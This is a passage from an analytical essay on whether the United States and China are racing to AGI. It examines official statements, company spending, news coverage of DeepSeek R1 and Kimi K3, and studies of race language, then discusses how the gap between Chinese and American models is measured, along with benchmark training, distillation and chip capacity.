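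Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. The White House said they agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). It also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

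In this agreement, "superintelligence" just means AI, including spam filters, so the agreement isn't proof that China has adopted superintelligence as a goal. Trump had already renamed AI "superintelligence" at the United Nations General Assembly, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). Readers of American statements now have the same difficulty as translators of 通用人工智能, because an official term can refer either to ordinary software or to something far beyond human ability.

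The incident channel isn't evidence against a race either. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and both kept building nuclear weapons for decades.

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China was not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence before the United States, "at any rate in public". They added that the two countries had not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Both points seem to describe the official record fairly.

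### What low spending can show

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the end of its initial public offering, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba's 2025 spending plan averages about $17.5 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of over $160 billion each.

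Chinese companies can't spend as freely as American ones, so such figures don't show that they aren't really trying to build AGI, although people often draw that conclusion. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and Liang has complained that Chinese investors want quick returns. Chan himself says that necessity explains part of the Chinese approach. A company that wanted AGI as badly as OpenAI does, but had a tenth of the money and too few chips, would work hard on efficiency, much as DeepSeek does.

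It makes more sense to compare a company's spending with its own past spending. Alibaba's three-year budget is larger than everything it invested in the ten years to 2024, which suggests a serious commitment, though not necessarily to AGI. The scientists' doubts could also explain low spending on chips. Someone who thinks that AGI will come from robots or from imitating the brain has no reason to buy 100,000 chips for a language model, so Zhu would probably spend little on chips even if AGI were his only goal.

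High spending is equally poor evidence of intent, though it is a much better guide to what a company will be able to do. Amazon would build data centres to rent out even if nobody there believed in AGI.

### Whether a country has to aim at AGI to build it first

Even if Sheehan and Chan are right that the Chinese government isn't trying to build AGI, China could still be first. The American government isn't building AGI either, and if the United States gets there first, it will be because of its companies. Several Chinese companies are also trying to build AGI, so the government's priorities would prevent China from being first only if the government stopped those companies or diverted their resources.

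A company can also build AGI while aiming at something else. The Google researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 were working on translation. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the paid work it can do, which is close to what the Chinese government says it wants. By pushing AI into factories, hospitals and offices, the government is working towards roughly that. If the AI+ Initiative succeeded completely, China might have AGI by OpenAI's definition without ever having made it a goal.

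China isn't the most likely country to build AGI first. A government that cares mostly about applications will put less into the largest and riskiest experiments, where American companies already have a head start. Not aiming for AGI makes China less likely to build it first, but doesn't rule it out. A country can also try and fail, as Japan did with its Fifth Generation project.

Aims can also change much faster than data centres. The evidence that Chinese leaders aren't racing covers only their choices so far, and an American breakthrough or a crash programme by the US government could change their minds within weeks. To spot such a change, ChinaTalk suggests watching whether the government or big investors start to pool their resources and whether their public statements change in tone.

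## News coverage of DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026

Most people learn about Chinese AI from news about new models, such as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, rather than from Chinese policy documents. Both were very good models, and reporters were right to treat them as important. But some reporters also said that America's lead was over, which neither release showed.

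### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It was roughly as good as OpenAI's o1, much cheaper to use, and free to download. The following Monday, investors sold shares in technology companies. Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, cutting its value by $593 billion, a record one-day loss for a company on Wall Street, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) makes a weaker claim in its first sentence than in its title, stating only that the model "could threaten" American dominance.

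Much of the alarm came from many reports that DeepSeek had built its model for $5.6 million, while American companies were spending hundreds of millions or even billions. DeepSeek had published this figure a month before the crash, in its technical report on V3, the model it later turned into R1. It calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek also wrote that this left out its earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the 2,048 Nvidia chips it used, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy.

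The number was for V3 rather than R1, but DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost only about $294,000 more.

The serious mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with everything American companies spend on AI, including their data centres. Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If so, DeepSeek's run cost perhaps a fifth as much, not a hundredth, and it came half a year later, when training had become cheaper for everyone. Amodei was arguing for tighter export controls and had a reason to play down what DeepSeek had done, but he did compare one training run with another.

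### A second "Sputnik moment"

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", applying to the United States a phrase that journalists had used for AlphaGo's effect on China. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the most alarmist commentators described China as "leapfrogging" the United States.

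Comparing R1 to Sputnik gets the order of events wrong. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States had no satellite, and it launched its first about four months later. DeepSeek took about as long to match OpenAI's o1, so it was in the position of the Americans. OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out.

Andreessen's phrase works better as a description of the shock. Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told CJR, an American magazine about journalism, that before DeepSeek she had believed China's best researchers tend to end up in the United States. Many of her readers probably believed this too, and R1 gave them good reason to stop believing it. But in Monash Lens' *DeepSeek’s AI*, a researcher who studies news about new technologies warns that such metaphors can raise hopes and fears beyond what the evidence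 supports.

### How the judgement changed

In an interview CJR published in March 2025, Viola Zhou gave a more careful account. She agreed that R1 challenged the idea that better models always need more chips. But she pointed out that DeepSeek had started buying Nvidia chips very early, and that its methods built on research Silicon Valley had done with a lot of chips. She didn't think companies like DeepSeek were already overtaking American ones.

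Investors also changed their minds about Nvidia, whose shares they had sold because they thought efficient models would reduce demand for chips. The company's value passed $4 trillion in July 2025, well above its level before the crash. Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered more than two million H200s, worth over $50 billion, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026).

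A year after R1, DW expected American companies to keep their lead in computing power and thought each country might lead in different parts of AI. These predictions were much more cautious than talk of a "crisis" or "leapfrogging". But DW also wrote that DeepSeek had matched American models "at a fraction of the cost", without mentioning which expenses the reported cost left out.

### Kimi K3's first two days

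Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. That day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said China appeared to be "rapidly erasing" the American lead. On Friday, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

The main evidence in Friday's article came from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that people see. In Arena's broader ranking for text, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had stopped being Anthropic's flagship model in June. These results are impressive for a model that cost 40% less to use, but they show only that America had lost its lead in front-end coding.

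Other reporters drew weaker conclusions from much the same evidence. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, cited the same coding result and wrote that the gap "could be closing faster than expected". The Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) described K3 as "catching up", though it also quoted someone who thought K3 might be the biggest release of the year. The word "plunge" had also come to mean a smaller fall. Fortune (2026) used it for a drop of just over 2.4% in Meta's share price, about a seventh of Nvidia's one-day drop because of R1.

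Stories written on the day of a release also tend to make the newcomer look better than it will a few months later. Suppose an American company releases a better model every January and July, and a Chinese company matches each one three months later. Reporters can truthfully write every April and October that China has caught up, but the next American release puts it behind again three months later. Someone who reads only about the Chinese releases will think the gap has closed, even though the Chinese company still takes three months to match each American model.

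Something like this happened to both models. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, and K3 had slipped well down one ranking by September.

### One headline and the article under it

The main part of the headline on Chan and Castillo's Associated Press report of 15 September 2026 is "China closes the technology gap with the US". Further down, they write that K3 ranked third in July on a list from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and had since fallen to ninth.

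Reports that the gap is shrinking and reports that it is growing can both be true if they cover different periods. Suppose the best American model scored 40 on a test in the summer of 2025 and the best Chinese model scored 30. In July 2026 the best models from each country score 60 and 57, and in September they score 64 and 57. The gap in September is 7 points, down from 10 in the summer of 2025 but up from 3 in July.

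A fall from third to ninth can also sound worse than it is. K3 had not got worse, but American companies had released newer models. Eight models were now ahead of it, and the reporters mention only four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, so some of these must have had more than one model on the list. The rank doesn't show whether K3's score was close to the best or far behind it. It also doesn't show where China stood overall, since another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released an improved model in August.

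Someone who read only the headline would think that China was still gaining in September, or perhaps that it had drawn level, because "closes the gap" can mean either. They would not learn that Meta and SpaceXAI had overtaken the most talked-about Chinese model of the summer. The article is also confusing on this point, since the reporters conclude that "China's AI lead is fluid" but describe nothing that puts China in the lead. A shorter and more accurate headline would have been "Chinese AI is close behind American, but its star model has slipped".

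### Counting race language in the news

These few prominent stories may not be typical. A team at CSET searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, published between 2012 and 2019, for passages that treat AI as a race or contest. The number of articles with such passages grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the language to explain the state of the world, and a smaller number used it to call for action.

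Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles published from 2012 to 2020 by 325 news sources in the United States. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and 1,702 uses of race language, or about 1.4%. Over 95% of the AI articles contained none of the four themes they looked for, which also included killer robots. Much of the AI coverage in those years was plain business news.

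The low figure is partly due to the method. The software searched for mentions of AI within 20 characters of terms such as "Sputnik", "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race". A search like this could easily miss "China just erased America's AI lead", which contains none of the listed terms. It could also wrongly count an article about an "AI competition" for schoolchildren.

More broadly, a search for race language doesn't separate competition between countries from competition between companies. *RheFrameDetect* (2021), which describes software for finding this language, counts a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook and IBM in speech-processing contests. DW quotes Xi Jinping as saying in his New Year address that many large AI models had been "competing in a race to the top". He was praising China's technology industry, and may well have meant Chinese companies competing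 with each other.

Of the 1,702 uses of race language counted in *Contending Frames*, 380 came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases for companies. That was more than came from any news outlet. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for about 30%. So a good deal of the race language was companies writing about themselves rather than news reporting. In the larger sample, the share of AI articles using race language peaked in 2015, then fell before levelling off. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that this language became established in specialist foreign policy outlets before 2015 and then spread to general ones. That's possible, but one wouldn't expect the share to fall if the language had been spreading.

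Other studies focus on coverage of China. *Digital technology races between China and the US* (Xie and Jiang, 2025) combined counting with close reading of 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology published in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal from 2016 to 2023. It found growing "techno-nationalism", the treatment of technology as a matter of national strength. However, classifying an article as techno-nationalist requires judgement, and the sample also covers subjects such as 5G and online shopping.

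Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, compared The Washington Post with the South China Morning Post by applying word lists to 3,055 articles and reading some of them. Both newspapers have owners with money in AI. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns The Washington Post, and Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post.

All these samples end before R1's release. A much smaller comparison covers DeepSeek, using 14 English-language articles from Chinese outlets and 13 from Western ones. Software classed 27% of the Western passages as negative and 8% as positive, compared with 17% negative and 18% positive for the Chinese passages. About two thirds were neutral in both groups. But tone is a poor guide to language about an AI race, because a sentence about Nvidia's falling share price would probably count as negative even if it didn't mention China.

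### Chinese state media

Chinese state media mostly present the race as an American obsession. In February 2025, the state broadcaster CGTN ran *Is DeepSeek America's 'Sputnik Moment'?*, in which the chair of a China forum at the London School of Economics called such comparisons too simple because the two countries depend so much on each other. *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (Zhou, 2025), an opinion article in China Daily, attributed the phrase to Western journalists' love of drama. Zhou quoted a Chinese economist who said DeepSeek's success was about open models beating closed ones, not about China passing the United States.

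The same columnist also wrote that trying to contain China was futile because "its rise is unstoppable". The columnist rejected the idea of a race but still seemed pleased that China was winning.

The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, did something similar in September 2026, in an article that the Russian state news agency Sputnik republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). The Chinese experts in it condemn American "zero-sum thinking", the belief that one country's gain must be another's loss. The article then cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American models only 2.7% ahead, and a bank's opinion that Kimi K3 had come close to them.

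Chinese state media have an interest in saying both that there is no race and that the gap between the United States and China is tiny. Denying the race weakens the case for export controls, and a tiny gap suggests that the controls have failed. State media are good evidence of how the Chinese government wants foreigners to see the rivalry, but weaker evidence of what it thinks in private.

### Asking a chatbot who will lead

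The China Daily columnist also quoted DeepSeek's chatbot, which answered a question about the Sputnik comparison by describing China as having risen from "follower" to "parallel runner", or even leader in some areas. The columnist accepted that the answer wasn't the company's position but thought it had "symbolic weight" as a synthesis of what people write online.

A model's answer about which country will lead in AI can depend heavily on the language of the question. For *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked R1 "Which country will lead the AI race?" in English and in Chinese. In English, the model reasoned for 33 seconds and gave the United States "a slight edge", with China as the strongest challenger. In Chinese, it produced no reasoning, and its answer credited China's "remarkable achievements" in AI to the leadership of the Communist Party and promised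 cooperation with other countries.

The English answer can be summarised as "America will win", but the Chinese answer is a patriotic statement that doesn't name a winner.

Marjanović and colleagues call this part of their work anecdotal. The question is one of a few they wrote themselves, and chatbots often answer the same question differently on a second try. They also word the question with "win" in one place and "lead" in another, which could matter because a country can lead without winning. But other examples make the result more believable. When they asked in Chinese whether one fictional country should share its energy technology with another, R1 began describing China's foreign policy. This may be partly because Chinese regulations require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

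*Echoes of Power* (2025) reports political bias in both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, mostly in emphasis and wording, though DeepSeek also refused some questions. A larger study, *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compared R1 with an OpenAI model in three languages. It relied mainly on another OpenAI model to rate anti-American sentiment, and a person checked only some of the ratings, so the results may reflect biases that the two OpenAI models share.

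A chatbot asked who will build AGI first bases its answer on text people have written, including news stories about the race, so it has no special information about the outcome. Unless it can search the web, it also has no information about events after its training ended. When a newspaper quotes the answer, readers may mistake it for an independent opinion.

### Whether race reporting helps cause a race

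Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has feared since 2018 that talk of an AI race could start one. That year, he and Stephen Cave argued that such talk is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Officials afraid of losing may spend more and regulate less, and the other country may then do the same. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) similarly warns that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety precautions less likely.

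Politicians do use race talk in this way. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that the United States should "outrace" China in innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him and argues that such talk weakens regulation at home and reduces international agreements to "toothless statements of principle". But Cruz might well have opposed the rules anyway. A politician who had supported them and changed sides after reading about DeepSeek would be better evidence that race talk weakens regulation.

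The effect of the coverage is also hard to separate from the effect of the models. After R1 came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would bring some releases forward. He was reacting to a competitor's product, which he would surely have noticed without any headlines.

Some of the policy came before these headlines. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, more than two years before R1. Amadori and colleagues quote journalists who came away from private conversations with senior members of the Biden administration thinking that every decision on AI was meant to stop China "beating us to the AI punch". These officials had their own intelligence about China, but earlier stories could still have influenced them, since race language was appearing in the news by 2015.

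Most of this evidence consists of people describing AI development as a race, and doesn't measure the effects of that language. Researchers could give some people a story that describes a race and others the same facts without the race, then ask both groups how much safety testing they would give up to stay ahead. That would show whether the language changes readers' opinions. It would be much harder to find out whether it changes what governments do.

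Race coverage also seems to affect what journalists can learn. Viola Zhou told CJR that Chinese entrepreneurs avoid the English-language press because "whatever they say becomes part of a US-China story". Foreign reporters struggle to get visas, so many cover China from abroad. If Chinese founders won't talk, it's easier to quote American investors and officials, who often talk about a race. Zhou got a different impression from DeepSeek's researchers, who were discussing technical problems with American researchers on social media and seemed proudest of having done something new.

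Journalists can fairly reply that they didn't invent the rivalry. The White House declared in its 2025 plan that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The American government restricts chip sales, the Chinese government is trying to replace American chips, and companies on both sides compare their models with each other's. Even *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which criticizes race talk, accepts that in practice a race has "long since established itself". A reporter who left this out would also mislead readers.

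This is a good reason to report that the two countries are rivals and that the American government calls it a race. It doesn't justify announcing that China has "erased" America's lead because of one coding test, or treating a new model as evidence of who will build AGI first. DW's article from January 2026 is more careful. It puts "race" in quotation marks in its title and attributes the talk of dominance to the White House. It also quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that China is "certainly not" pursuing a strategy of AI dominance, so readers can see that the two countries may have different goals.

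## How far Chinese models are behind American ones, and how this is measured

One estimate available in July 2026 put the best Chinese model six weeks behind the American ones, another put it five months behind, and a third put Chinese models at 6% worse. The estimates were based on different tests and ways of counting, and none contained an obvious mistake. On broad measures of ability, most estimates for 2025 and 2026 put the gap at four to nine months.

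### Turning scores into months

A figure in months takes four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark, or an index that combines several.
2. Record the best score that any model from each country had reached by each date.
3. Take the best Chinese score and find when American models were at that level.
4. Count the months from then until the Chinese model came out, or until today.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Three of Epoch's scores are enough for an example:

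| Model | Country | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | United States | 25 March 2025 | 144.0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | United States | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | China | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 |

Qwen3 scored 145.3, which was higher than Gemini (25 March) and lower than o3 (16 April), so American models passed its level between those dates. Qwen3 was four months behind counting from Gemini, or a little over three counting from o3. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 145.3 on about 4 April, which makes the delay 3.7 months.

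The choice of date can matter more than this. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, four months before releasing it. Counting from the announcement gives a lag of seven months instead of three, though OpenAI may have changed the model before release.

Epoch repeats the calculation for every day, so the gap grows each day that no Chinese company releases a better model. At the end of December 2025 the best Chinese score was still 145.3, and the gap, measured from o3's release, had grown to eight and a half months. According to Epoch, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023. The shortest was four months and the longest was 14, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

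The decimals in such figures mean little. Epoch AI's margin of error for Qwen3's score runs from 141.9 to 148.4, which includes the scores of both American models. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of three points moves the date by about two and a half months. A fair summary of the example would be "about four months, give or take two or three."

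### What the measures showed in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI, 2026). It used a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. CAISI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, with the chance of success given by 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

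CAISI then scaled the scores so that each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds. It would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was eight months behind.

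*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, is the source of both the six-week and five-month figures for Kimi K3. The six-week figure is based on the index of Artificial Analysis, the testing company that ranked K3 third in July. The five-month figure is based on a preliminary estimate of K3's score on Epoch's index. K3 is unusually good at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index.

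Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much weaker outside frontend coding. The Decoder reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models came close to 90%. British and American government testers wrote in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was also well below the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

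Percentages are harder to interpret than months. On Arena's ranking for front-end coding, K3 scored 1,679 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, which put K3 3% ahead. That percentage depends on where Arena sets zero, which is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every score, K3 would be 8% ahead. Only the 48-point difference is meaningful. By the usual formula for such ratings, it implies that voters would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time.

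The Global Times took its figure of a 2.7% American lead from Stanford University's AI Index, and Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives the same figure. The index's 2025 edition based its comparison on Arena's scores, and the 2026 figure probably comes from them too. If so, the lead means that voters preferred the American model's answers slightly more often, which doesn't measure how close either country is to AGI.

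The 6% figure is from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, which described the June gap as a record low, down from 9% in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October China Daily called its figure of 3% "the lowest on record". A record low is meaningful only within one series of measurements, and Stanford had already published a lower figure, 2.7%, in April.

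Epoch AI found in May that, since January, the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones. This is close to a comparison of Chinese and American models, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best models from each country, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
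| Caixin Global, on Stanford's AI Index | best models, published April 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and American models, June 2026 | 6% |
| scaling01, on Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, on Epoch's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

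Some of the disagreement may reflect real change, since K3 is stronger than DeepSeek V4 and came out three months later. But the last two rows are about the same model in the same week, and the difference between them comes entirely from the choice of tests.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that Chinese models are six to eight months behind American ones (Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). He was right on the Artificial Analysis index, but K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*. The Artificial Analysis result is more relevant to someone choosing a coding assistant. Epoch's index is the better guide for AGI because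 it is broader, and AGI by definition covers most cognitive tasks.

All these figures are now months old, and companies in both countries have released stronger models since.

### Training for the test, and scores near the maximum

Companies choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model, on 19 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 found none that tested cyber skills, long documents or serious mathematics. DeepSeek's own results similarly put V4 level with American models that were two months old, rather than eight. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, and included some that nobody outside could have trained on.

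A company can also train a model on problems similar to those in a public benchmark, which raises the model's score more than its ability. CAISI's software engineering results seem at first to show DeepSeek doing this. V4 solved 74% of tasks on a public benchmark, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5, but on PortBench, CAISI's private test, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

However, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same pattern, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the private one. Perhaps both companies trained for the public test, or perhaps PortBench is harder and separates good models from the best. Either way, these numbers don't show that Chinese companies train for public tests more than American ones do. Mowshowitz thinks, though, that K3 performs better on benchmarks than in practical use.

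CAISI also has a stake in the result. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and a long Chinese delay suggests that the controls are working. Outsiders can't check PortBench because it is private. However, CAISI checked its setup of V4 by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results, and it reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

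Good models get similar scores on old benchmarks. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and V4 scored 97%, but on a harder test of abstract reasoning they scored 79% and 46%. The leading model can't score above 100%, so the follower will close the gap on the mathematics contest as it improves, even if it stays just as far behind in ability.

Small differences between high scores can also represent large differences in ability. A model that improves from 97% to 99% makes a third as many mistakes, and its odds of success triple. On CAISI's scale this is the same improvement as going from 50% to 75%.

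### Models that the public cannot use

The delay in months is the time since an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now, so it barely changes when an American company makes a big advance. When Gemini 3 Pro raised the American record on Epoch's index from about 150 to 154 on 18 November 2025, the American lead grew from 5 points to nearly 9, but the delay grew by only one day.

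This may explain why Epoch's figures from May 2026 seem inconsistent. Open-weight models were four months behind, but they were also 8 points behind. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

The gap can also be measured by how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. This requires a forecast and knowledge of how capable the leader's models are. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organisations. K3's rankings did not include Mythos Preview, according to RANE's *Moonshot's K3 matches capabilities of advanced U.S. AI models* (2026). Using Anthropic's published results, scaling01 estimated that Mythos would score 161 on Epoch's index, where K3 scored about 155.5, and that Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027.

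That is a delay of 11 months from the announcement. The delay is more than 12 months if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using a version of Mythos. It is nine months if only public models are considered, because the count then starts from Claude Fable 5, which scored almost as high and came out in June.

The American government has also affected these dates. It temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Holding back an American model for two months can shrink the gap between public models by two months, even if no Chinese company improves anything.

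Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they probably hold them back for less time than American companies do, since they are trying to win customers from better-known rivals and, in scaling01's view, do less safety testing. Comparisons of public models therefore probably understate the American lead, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

### Open-weight and closed models

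Chinese companies mostly publish their models and American companies mostly don't, so comparing the two countries also means comparing two ways of doing business. A company in any country has less reason to spend a billion dollars training a model if it plans to give the model away, though publishing a model doesn't itself make it worse.

The United States has at times been behind in open-weight models. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which scored 139.6 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 139.3 in January, so by the method above OpenAI's open model was six and a half months behind China's. OpenAI had far better models that it kept closed, so this gap mostly reflects what it wanted to release openly rather than what it could build.

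A government worried about who might control AGI should compare the best American and Chinese models, whether open or closed. Chinese companies have often led in open models, which are the only relevant ones for a factory that wants to run a model on its own computers.

### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a typical case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The case comes from one of more than 300 documents that Reuters reviewed for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). The practice is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

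In September 2026 American federal agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts did not think distillation was the only explanation for China's progress.

US Commerce Department officials had raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing definite. On 27 July the Chinese commerce ministry in turn accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)).

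American developers do build on Chinese models. Cursor did so with Kimi K2.5, and Hsiao (2026) also reports the practice in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. This differs from what the Americans complain about, because a company that publishes an open-weight model expects others to build on it.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each side has a motive for its account. The official's explanation implies that the export controls have not failed, while the other gives Chinese companies credit for good engineering.

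The papers Reuters found show that the practice is widespread, but they can't show that it explains Chinese companies' best models. In a paper from February 2026, researchers trained a small model on plans written by GPT-4o, an American model from 2024. A version of GPT-4o scored 130 on Epoch's index. Chinese models had reached 145 by July 2025, which they could not have done merely by copying GPT-4o.

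One delayed release suggests that Chinese companies save time by distilling American models, which means training on their answers. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 launch date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. According to a source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, this was partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The source did not say how much of the delay this caused.

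scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration and found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. That might be when large-scale distillation began. It might also be when Chinese companies started training for the tasks in that index, or just a sign that catching up is easier than leading, and scaling01 doesn't consider it a good estimate. Mowshowitz thinks that distillation from Claude is part of K3's story and nowhere near all of it. He adds that Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little, so proof that a company distils a model is not proof that it gains much.

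Distillation has probably saved Chinese companies some months, more for some skills than for others. A company could test this properly by training the same model twice, with and without answers from American models, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

### Chips and data centres

China is much further behind in computing capacity than in models. Huawei runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. In November 2026 Epoch put this at about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

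The gap in data centre capacity can also be expressed in months. In August 2024, the world's largest AI data centre had the capacity of about 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Horinger is therefore about 27 months behind.

A single site doesn't show a country's total computing power, and Chinese companies have spread their chips over many data centres. But China also appears to be far behind in the supply of new chips. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together give Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output of computing power. Epoch expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 and the per-gigabyte ratio to rise to 9 by 2028, which would still give Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output.

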